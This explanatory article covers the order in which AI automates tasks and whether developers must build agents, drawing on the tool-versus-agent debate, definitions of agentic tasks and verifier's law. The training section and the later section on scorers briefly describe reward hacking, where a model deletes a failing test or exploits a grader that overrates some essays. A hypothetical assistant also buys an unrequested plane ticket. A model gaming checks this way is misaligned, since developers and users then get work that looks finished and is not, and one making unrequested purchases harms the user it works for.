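# Which tasks AI automates first, and whether AI agents are an unavoidable aim of development

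## Tools, agents and automation: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) automates some tasks before others. Machine translation, for instance, was an everyday product years before any program could find and repair a fault in a large piece of software by itself. Researchers disagree about what determines this order, and about the related question of whether AI companies will be driven to build agents. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing their results and choosing again, with little human direction between steps. The alternative is usually called tool AI, a system that returns information or a proposal and leaves the decision and the action to a person.

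### From language model to agent

Most current agents are built around a language model. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the function again produces sentences, answers and computer code. On its own, the model can only produce text.

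A model becomes an agent when developers wrap it in a fairly ordinary program, which they call a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call, such as a web search or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final message and control returns to the user. A single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

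The model in Codex retains nothing between queries, so its only information about earlier steps is in the prompt, which gets longer with every call. Each model has a maximum prompt length, called its context window, so the harness has to replace the record of earlier steps with a summary when it grows too long. The summary can omit details. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, warns users that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost.

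The same guide uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its example of a run. A software test is a small program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right answer. Suppose a shop's code should take 10% off any order of £100 or more, and one test fails. Anthropic's six steps, filled in with this invented fault, look like this:

1. The model requests a run of all the tests, and the harness runs them.
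2. The error message enters the prompt: for an order of exactly £100, the test expected 90 and got 100.
3. The model requests a search for the files that mention discounts.
4. It requests the contents of the likeliest file, where one line applies the discount only to orders *greater than* £100.
5. It requests an edit that changes the line to "greater than or equal to".
6. It requests another run of the tests. They pass, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

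The user supplied one sentence at the start. Nobody could have specified the edit in step 5 in advance, because it depended on the file in step 4, and the choice of file depended on the error in step 2. If the second run had revealed a new failure, the loop would have repeated.

The same loop that fixes tests can search a legal database or fill in web forms if it is given different tools, though how well it does so depends on the model. Anthropic also offers the loop as a software package that other developers can build into their own products, with controls over tools, permissions and cost, as its documentation page *Agent loop* explains.

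### How developers train the models

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and code and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, this is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the function, to lower the penalty. No person has to mark any answers, since the text already contains them. Because people write about their plans, mistakes and repairs, a model that predicts their writing well also learns a good deal about how people get things done.

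In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For the failing test, a developer might have the model try the repair sixteen times, score each run 1 if all tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, and adjust the parameters to favour the successful runs. Because the score applies to the whole run, training can strengthen an early step, such as reading the error message properly, that only helps several steps later.

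This is a large part of why developers use reinforcement learning for agents, but the method has requirements that pretraining doesn't. Something must score each attempt, and the score has to track what the developer wants. If the model deletes the failing test and the remaining ones pass, a scorer that only checks whether the tests pass gives that run a 1, and training makes deletion more likely. The model must also succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. A model with random parameters would almost never repair a bug by chance, so pretraining comes first. Developers usually add a shorter stage in between, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations that people have written or selected.

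### Tasks and jobs, automation and augmentation

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a translated letter, a repaired fault or a booked flight. A job is a set of tasks that one person is responsible for. The difference matters when estimating how much work AI will replace. If a programmer spends four hours of a forty-hour week on failing tests and AI takes over all of that work, a tenth of the programmer's time is freed, but the job still exists. The employer may then want fewer programmers, or more software from the same number. Which happens depends on the demand for software, so it can't be predicted from the AI system's abilities alone. The question of what AI automates first is therefore initially about tasks.

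Automation, as the word is used here, means that AI does a task without a person doing any part of it except, at most, checking the result. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does part of the task. A programmer who reads a finished repair and accepts it is on the automation side of the line. One who takes a suggestion about the cause and then writes the repair is on the other. (The line gets blurry when checking takes as long as doing.)

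Whether a tool automates or augments also depends on the size of the task one has in mind. A route planner automates working out a route and augments driving. Automation doesn't always need an agent. The planner produces one answer and stops, as does a program that translates a letter or sorts spam from other mail, and each has taken over a task that people used to do.

### Where the dispute began

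The route planner was also the favourite example of Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell had repeatedly been asked to assess the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This charity was concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across intellectual work. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky and Tallinn argued over whether an AGI would have to act at all. Karnofsky thought that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could simply report them. He sketched it as a two-line program that computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction.

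Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, first objected that the calculation might itself be dangerous, for example if the system seized resources to compute a better answer. His more lasting objection was that the arrangement is unstable, because someone could make the predictor part of a powerful agent just by connecting a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

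Tallinn has turned out to be right on that narrow point. The harness of a coding agent is roughly the kind of master program he described, a loop that queries a text predictor for the next action and executes it. OpenAI publishes the code for its harness, and many reasonable people have been tempted to connect a predictor to such a loop. But Tallinn's example was a master program told to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, and the existence of coding agents shows only that the connection is easy to make, not that disaster follows from it.

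Karnofsky gave the distinction its standard form a year later. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, set out two instruction sets with the same first step: calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given an existing data set *D*. The second step of a tool is to summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that score well. The second step of an agent is to execute *A*. (Some accounts misdate the essay. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* has May 2013, which can't be right, because the essay carries an update from September 2012.)

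Karnofsky held that tool-AGI was possible and that it should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He based this partly on existing software, practically all of which could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with their scores and let someone else do the speaking. He also had an intuition, though he said he wasn't highly confident of it, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. A programmer who can separate those steps from the execution can leave the execution out.

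He did consider the reply that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He wrote that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is an argument about what developers *ought* to do, and it gives little reason to expect that they will hold back.

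The separation Karnofsky relied on exists in at least some of today's agent products. Claude Code has a "plan" mode, in which it explores the files and proposes changes without editing the source, which comes close to Karnofsky's tool. In "manual" mode it asks before each edit or command. In "auto" mode a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Users can switch between modes with a keystroke, but in recent versions Anthropic has made auto the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, so in this case the default is the agent.

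Karnofsky's scheme also fits the run above poorly because its data set *D* is fixed. The system makes one calculation and produces a complete recommendation that a person can look over. In the run, *D* grew with every step, and no program could have displayed the whole sequence for approval at the outset because the later steps didn't exist until the earlier ones had run. A person can still approve each step as it comes up, but this is more tiresome than reading a route off a map. Karnofsky partly anticipated the difficulty. He allowed that a tool might take a few safe, predetermined actions to collect data, and that programmers might remove steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Taken far enough, these changes would gradually turn a tool into something much like an agent.

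An oracle is easy to confuse with a tool. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this restricted design was hard to control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses oracles alongside "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended aims. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the chapter, an oracle might be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent confined to giving answers. The term specifies only the system's output. Karnofsky objected to discussions that assumed a confined agent, because his tool was meant to have no aims that needed confining.

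Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute soon answered with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Gwern argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools and outcompete them commercially. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed ways to build powerful AI that is not an agent.

### Two questions and the link between them

Which tasks AI automates first and whether developers have to build agents are separate questions. Some tasks need only a single good answer, so someone could know the whole order of automation without knowing whether agents play any part in it. Developers might also build agents for reasons that have little to do with automating paid work, such as military advantage or scientific curiosity.

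Many of the most valuable tasks may be impossible to do well in a single answer, which would turn demand for automation into demand for agents. If repairing a program takes a series of actions that each depend on the last, a buyer who wants that task automated is asking for an agent, whether or not anyone uses the word. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, a systems administrator described a small-scale version of this. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent a natural one in automating any process.

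He also said that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises. His example covers only work he already understood and didn't want to do by hand. Where a person wants to stay involved, or where approving each step takes little effort compared with the value of the result, a person using a tool can meet the demand for the finished work. So the strength of the link depends on how much of the valuable work needs a chain of actions, and on how much effort it takes to keep a person in that chain.

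## What counts as an agentic task

Estimating how much valuable work needs a chain of actions requires a way to recognise such work. Researchers have proposed many definitions of agency, but nearly all of them describe AI systems, while the order of automation concerns tasks.

### Definitions of an agentic system

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) defined "agentic planning" as making and carrying out plans to reach some objective, based on a model of the world. His example was a person planning and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. The traveller uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. To qualify, a machine has to come close enough to this pattern that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it follows the pattern,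 but it doesn't need a tidy planning algorithm or a written-out objective.

Under this definition, a system can plan agentically for a single action, and even one that can only answer questions may qualify. But writing out a business plan on request doesn't by itself qualify a language model, because the model may not be choosing its output to promote any objective. Carlsmith's examples of agentic planners include AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi) and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars.

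Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no definition. They listed four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
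- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its developers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

For example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system does all of this itself when given the topic.

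OpenAI's definition is also a matter of degree. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues defined "agenticness" as how far a system can achieve "complex goals in complex environments" while adapting and working with little direct supervision. They split it into goal complexity, environmental complexity (how many domains, parties and tools are involved, and over how long), adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution. In one of their examples, a program that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has more goal complexity than one that only sorts the same questions by subject. Neither program does anything except answer, so a system can rank higher on this scale while remaining a pure tool in Karnofsky's sense.

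Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, graded agents by autonomy alone, which they defined as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show how the levels differ, they imagined one system, with the same model and tools throughout, being asked at each level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

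An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent, perhaps keeping the data analysis and delegating the reading. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plan and choice of literature. An approver hears from the agent only when something blocks it, such as a login screen, or when it needs approval for a decision. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels unchanged.

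### Why the task needs its own definition

In Feng and colleagues' example, producing a report on generative AI takes roughly the same chain of searches, readings and decisions at all five levels of autonomy. The person makes most of the decisions at the operator level, and the agent makes all of them at the observer level. The level therefore describes how the system is designed, not the chain of steps the task requires.

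Judging whether a task is agentic by the tool used for it causes mistakes in both directions. If a company sells a translation "agent", people may conclude that translation needs agents and overestimate the demand for them. If analysts write reports with a chatbot, people may conclude that report-writing needs no chain of actions, even though the analysts carry out those actions themselves.

Researchers who build benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) disagree about this too. *AgentVQA* (2026) classes questions about images as agentic if the answers must inform an action. By that definition, deciding where to tap on a screen is agentic, even if the decision requires only one look at one image. *System1-Arena* (2026) reserves the term for sequences in which each action changes what the model observes next, and tests single decisions separately. The second definition is more useful here,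 because deciding on one tap is only part of an agentic task, and a tool could make that decision.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offered a definition that really is about the task. Let *I* be the best expected score on a task when the system can act, observe and act again, and let *S* be the best expected score for a single answer. The task is agentic if

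(*I* − *S*) / *I* > *δ*

where *δ* is a threshold that may differ between tasks. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the best interactive approach repairs 80% of a set of program faults and the best single answer repairs 30%. The ratio is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8, or about 0.63, so most of the achievable success comes from interaction. If the corresponding scores for translating letters were 95% and 93%, the ratio would be about 0.02. Since the threshold can vary, the formula works better for ranking tasks than for dividing them into two groups.

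### A test with four properties

The formula requires scores that nobody has for most kinds of work. A rougher test is to imagine giving the whole task to a competent stranger in one message, and then to check for four properties:

1. Dependence: later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and the stranger couldn't have worked those results out beforehand.
2. Open goal: the message leaves the stranger to settle how to do the work, or what would count as a good result.
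3. Long unsupervised work: the stranger can carry on for a long time before needing direction.
4. Outside effects: the work changes something in the world besides producing an answer.

The test uses a stranger instead of a real AI product to keep it about the task, since a product might have been designed to stop and ask at every step. Three of the properties are close to ones in Chan and colleagues' list, and long unsupervised work resembles OpenAI's independent execution. The test leaves out goal-directedness and Carlsmith's models of the world because they describe the worker, not the task.

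Dependence matters most. Without it, the stranger could plan the entire job at the outset, or divide it among a hundred people working at once. Kim and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that this has practical consequences. They compared single agents with teams of agents on six benchmarks, all of which they considered agentic, while holding the computing budget equal. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the mean score from 0.349 to 0.631. In a test of crafting objects in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, and the worst kind scored 0.170 against 0.568. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the work: agents can research different aspects of a company in parallel, but crafting has to happen in order. (The teams also spent part of their fixed budget on messages to one another, so this isn't a clean measure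 of dependence.)

The other properties make a task more agentic if dependence is already there. An open goal comes closest to being a second requirement, as the thermostat below shows. Applied to a range of cases, the test gives these results:

| Task | Dependence | Open goal | Long unsupervised work | Outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a room at 20°C | Yes, by a fixed rule | No | Yes | Yes |
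| Working out a driving route | No | No | No | No |
| Driving to the airport | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing one chess move | No | No | No | No |
| Translating a 500-page book | Hardly | A little | Yes | No |
| Writing a short program in one pass | No | A little | No | No |
| Debugging a large program | Yes | Partly | Often | Some |
| Compiling a report from the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
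| Booking a trip | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |

### The hard cases

A task calls for an agent when nobody can write down the right responses beforehand as a short rule. A thermostat's task fails this test, even though it has many of the properties of an agentic task. The thermostat runs for years without direction, it changes the temperature of a real room, and each reading reflects what the heating did earlier. But its designers settled the response to every possible reading in advance, so it has nothing left to choose as it runs.

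Choosing a chess move is the reverse case, in which a system that plans does a non-agentic task. The task isn't agentic because the position contains practically everything relevant, the rules define success completely, and the answer is one move. AlphaZero, which does it superbly, is still an agentic planner by Carlsmith's definition, because it selects moves by looking ahead to their consequences. A whole game does have dependence, since nobody knows the opponent's replies in advance. Even then, a player could get through it by showing a chess program each new position and playing the move it gives.

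The comparison between Google Maps and a self-driving car, which dates back to Karnofsky and Tallinn's conversation, illustrates the same point. Google Maps uses a map, a destination and traffic data to produce one route, and recalculates if the driver misses a turning. When a car drives the route, each use of the brake changes its position and how other drivers respond, and the instruction "take me to the airport" specifies none of this. Carlsmith believed, though he said he hadn't investigated, that self-driving cars combine route planning much like that of Google Maps with short-term prediction of behaviour on the road. If so, a self-driving car contains a tool like Google Maps. Getting across town is an agentic task whether a self-driving car does it or a person does it with a route planner, but in the second case the person supplies everything that makes it agentic.

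A task can take a long time without being very agentic. A 500-page book with 300 words a page has 150,000 words, so a translator who managed 2,500 words a day would need 60 working days. But the whole text is available from the start. The translator has to keep terms consistent between chapters, and with a shared glossary many people could do this while translating in parallel. Writing to the author about an untranslatable pun would add a small agentic element. Carlsmith listed translation among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning, at least at the levels of performance current in 2021. This matters for measures of AI progress based on how long a task takes a person, because two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how much their steps depend on one another.

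Some programming tasks are agentic and others are not. Kim and colleagues contrast HumanEval with SWE-bench. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems whose prompts contain everything the model needs. SWE-bench uses real faults from public software projects, and to fix them the model needs error messages that don't exist until somebody runs the code, as with the shop discount described earlier.

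Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "agentic" in their sense is relative to what current models can do, so faults that need several rounds today may need only one answer from a better model. That is probably true of the shop discount. A good enough model, given all the shop's files at once, could notice the wrong "greater than" without running a test. But no increase in ability would be enough if the fault came from an unrecorded setting on a customer's server. The formula, read literally, already accounts for this, because *S* is the best score that *any* single-answer function could get, and only hidden facts or chance can limit it. When Kim and colleagues refer to current models, they treat *S* as the best score today's models can get, which makes more tasks count as agentic. Better models will reduce that number, but tasks that depend on hidden facts will stay agentic unless someone records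 the facts in advance.

Compiling a report from the web involves dependence between steps, an open goal and a good deal of unsupervised work, because what one source contains determines what to search for next. It has almost no outside effects. Its output alone would make it a job for a tool, but producing that output takes an agent's loop. This contradicts the old distinction between tools and agents, which assumed that anything that only outputs information also works in a simple way.

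Booking a trip has all four properties, and the open goal causes more trouble than it first appears to. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of asking a system for flights to a conference. In one case, the system books an arrival just before the first session and a departure after the last. In another, it books a return flight for the morning of the final day because that flight is on sale. Both bookings fit the wording of the request. Outside effects also make a misreading costly. In a hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund.

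### Is agency only a description?

A sceptic can object that agency isn't a real property of anything. A stone perfectly maximises a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that gives 1 to the stone lying exactly where it lies and 0 to everything else. One can construct a similar function for any behaviour, so calling a system goal-directed doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

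Loose definitions of an agent can cover too much. Russell and Norvig's well-known textbook definition, one of seven quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Carlsmith notes that even a forest fire meets many proposed definitions, because it brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly.

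The objection has much less force against Carlsmith's own definition, which doesn't assume utility maximisation. Someone has to watch the stone before writing its utility function, so the function predicts nothing. But if we assume that a self-driving car is heading for the airport, we can predict that it will take another road if the police close the one it's on. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar idea in its definition, following earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, which is that an agent would change its behaviour if it became aware that its decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat wired the wrong way round, so that calling for heat cools the room, will keep calling for heat while the room gets colder. A person in the room would soon work out what had happened and do the opposite.

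Some cases are still unclear. Carlsmith couldn't say whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft* with long and flexible plans, represents the long-term consequences of its actions in anything like the required sense. He also thought confusion about such concepts was one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. That is a serious worry for claims about what AI systems want, but it matters less for classifying tasks, because a repair can depend on an error message that doesn't exist yet whether or not the repairer has real goals.

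### Is "agentic" only marketing?

The complaint about marketing is largely fair. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term still has no standard definition and may refer to a system that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps, or one that adapts over time. They quote OpenAI's current definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would include a spam filter. Anthropic's definition would exclude a spam filter because it requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools. Companies also have reasons to use the term broadly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software firm Salesforce aimed to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025, and a broad definition makes such a target easier to reach.

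Dignum and Dignum think the label claims too much for a different reason. They argue that true agency emerges only in relation to others, through norms and negotiation for example, and that most "agentic" AI is merely autonomous. Agency in this sense may be a sensible aim for designers of systems that have to work together, but it is too strict a condition for calling a task agentic. Repairing a program or searching for a cheap flight can require many actions that depend on earlier ones, with nobody to negotiate with.

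Because of these two complaints, the number of "agents" sold is not evidence of how much agentic work AI does. Neither complaint applies to the four properties, which anyone can check regardless of what a vendor calls its product.

### Agency by degrees

A set of separate scales withstands both objections. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. Two AI financial advisers might give equally good advice, but, as they point out, one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars has much greater efficacy than one that can only recommend trades.

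An agent can have high autonomy and low agency, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but less agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as autonomous but lacking agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but only within narrow confines. A single "agenticness" score would hide these differences. Some organisations already keep such scales separate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework written for use inside a large enterprise, assigns one level for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. The capability level informs the permission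 level but does not determine it.

Developers have more control over some of these properties than others. A travel company can let a system compare flights for an hour and leave the purchase to the customer, which removes the main outside effect. It can also have the system check in every few minutes, which removes most of the unsupervised work, or narrow the goal by asking the customer to fill in a long form about preferences. But later steps still depend on earlier results, because a person or system has to see which flights are available before deciding what to search for next.

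## What decides which tasks are automated first

When a task is automated depends on when AI becomes able to do it and when people hand it over, which can happen years apart. A law firm may keep paying people for work that AI could do, because checking the AI's output would take nearly as long as doing the work. A shop may give its customer complaints to a chatbot that can't handle them. So people don't hand over tasks in the same order that AI becomes able to do them, and the two orders have different causes.

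### Verifiability

For most of the history of computing, machines took over tasks whose rules somebody could write down. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the economic literature on automation and traced it to a 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues. Autor and colleagues distinguished routine work, which people can do by following explicit rules, from problem-solving and complex communication. They expected computers to replace people in routine work and assist them in the other tasks, and the evidence on demand for labour fitted this prediction. AI has since become good at many tasks that economists had rated as non-routine.

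In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes the change in which tasks can be automated to the way developers now produce software. Programmers in the 1980s could automate bookkeeping because they could specify every step. To make a neural network, developers specify an objective, and a training program searches for parameters that meet it. A task is therefore a good candidate for automation if a program can score attempts at it. Karpathy says the environment in which AI practises must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt.

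Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. Engineers may spend years building a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

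1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Repairing the faulty shop discount described earlier has at least the first four, if the tests are good. Deciding where to open the shop's next branch has almost none. Managers disagree about what makes a good location, the takings come in over years, the company can open only a few branches, and a successful one may have been lucky.

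Karpathy's list of requirements, unlike Wei's, includes being able to start the task again. A hostage negotiation doesn't meet this requirement because it can't be rerun, even though anyone can tell whether it ended well.

### From a scorer to a training environment

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create a reinforcement learning environment. To turn the sixteen scored attempts at the shop discount into such an environment, a developer saves a copy of the faulty code so that every attempt starts from the same state. The developer also adds thousands of other faults so that the model learns to repair programs in general.

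The training program can then compare each score with the group's average and favour the choices made in above-average attempts. If four of the sixteen attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all sixteen fail, or all sixteen pass, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that fault. A continuous reward, such as the share of tests passed, helps here because the training program can favour an attempt that passes nine tests out of ten over one that passes two, even though neither has fully repaired the code.

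Fast scoring matters because training takes many attempts. A scorer that takes five seconds per attempt can score 17,280 attempts a day on one machine, while a trial of a new diet might take years to produce a single score. Wei thinks the speed of iteration is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

A good way to score solutions is useful even when it isn't used to train a model. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. If an unsolved problem is valuable enough, solving it once is sufficient, even if the system does poorly on other problems, which would normally worry machine-learning researchers.

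People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition maths problem is trivial. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a thorough set of tests can check any number of programs quickly. How early a task is automated therefore depends partly on whether anyone has thought it worth paying to prepare such checks.

### Progress without an automatic scorer

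Wei's evidence for his law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have his first four properties. But he also says a benchmark without those properties would have difficulty becoming popular. This weakens the evidence a good deal, because it leaves few well-known tests of hard-to-score work where AI's results could have contradicted the law.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested AI models on tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, then collected 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of those tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them,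 with 7 meaning the manager could use the answer without edits.

Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Most of the tasks would have taken a person between one and ten hours. Nobody has an automatic scorer for most of this work, so models can evidently become useful at it without one. Karpathy allows for this. He says that when AI can't practise a task, it has to improve by imitation or by generalising from other tasks, though he considers these weaker routes.

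The differences between fields don't follow verifiability in any obvious way. Computer and mathematical tasks had a success rate of 55.6%, below community and social service at 61.5%. That comparison shows little, because the computing tasks were longer on average (about 20 hours against 11), raters in different fields may have different standards, and the models had to give a single written answer of at most 700 words. They also couldn't run code, which is what makes programming verifiable. The study is evidence against treating verifier's law as a limit on what AI can do, but it is much less informative about whether AI improves *fastest* where scoring is easy, which is the more plausible version of the law.

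Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, it improves on most tasks at once. They found a rising tide. Starting from a 60% success rate, tasks ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. The research organisation METR had found that success fell four times as steeply with task length, mostly on software and research tasks. At that rate, a tenfold increase in length would cut success from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the difference comes mainly from the kinds of task, since METR's were more likely to have one right answer.

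Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. If the trend continues, the success rate on most of the tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 for minimally sufficient work, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average person's. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

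A tide would also leave no clear order of automation, because AI would be improving at a similar rate on nearly every task. But every example in the study had to contain all the necessary information in its prompt, which ruled out opening files, using software or asking a colleague follow-up questions. The study therefore measured single answers and represents the agentic tasks described earlier least well.

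### Work that is hard to check and scores that mislead

Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Wei's examples are an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which anyone can propose in seconds but which would take years to evaluate. AI can already produce any number of essays and diets, but developers can't easily train it to make the essays accurate or the diets healthy, because accuracy and health effects take so long to check. AI therefore gets good at the easily checked parts of such tasks first.

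The way a task is phrased can also affect how hard it is to check. If an AI system reports a specific security hole in a program, an engineer can usually confirm it by carrying out the attack, but confirming a report that the program has no holes would mean ruling out every possible attack. By verifier's law, developers should find it easier to train AI to find holes than to train it to write software without any, although both are security work.

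When a task has no automatic scorer, developers can train a second model to imitate human ratings. This makes scoring fast and cheap, but less reliable. Suppose such a grader matches experts' ratings on 95% of ordinary essays. Training pushes the writing model towards whatever scores well, including the kinds of essay that the grader overrates, so after enough training the grader may be wrong about more than 5% of what the model writes. A model that deletes a failing test to make the rest pass, as in the earlier example, exploits a similar flaw in a simpler scorer.

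Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maths, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can measure watch time exactly and in enormous quantities, so AI can become extremely good at increasing it, whether or not the viewers are glad afterwards. Verifiability predicts that AI will get good at whatever the scorer measures, but if that differs from what people wanted, the task they had in mind is still not automated.

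### Data, physical presence and local knowledge

Pretraining gives models a head start on tasks for which people have left a large written record. Translation is one example, because people have published many texts in more than one language. A skilled negotiator's reading of a client's silence leaves hardly any record, so a model has little to imitate. Experts can add to the record by writing down what they know. When senior professionals turn their experience into training data, however, they help to build their own replacements, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call the "codifier's curse" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

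Physical work is hard to practise at scale. A developer can restore a program to its earlier state instantly and run thousands of copies, but a robot has to practise in real time, and anything it breaks must be replaced. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, so the 69% success rate they found for installation, maintenance and repair, the highest of any field, covers only the written part of the work. For example, a model may explain very well how to replace a boiler valve, but someone else still has to replace it.

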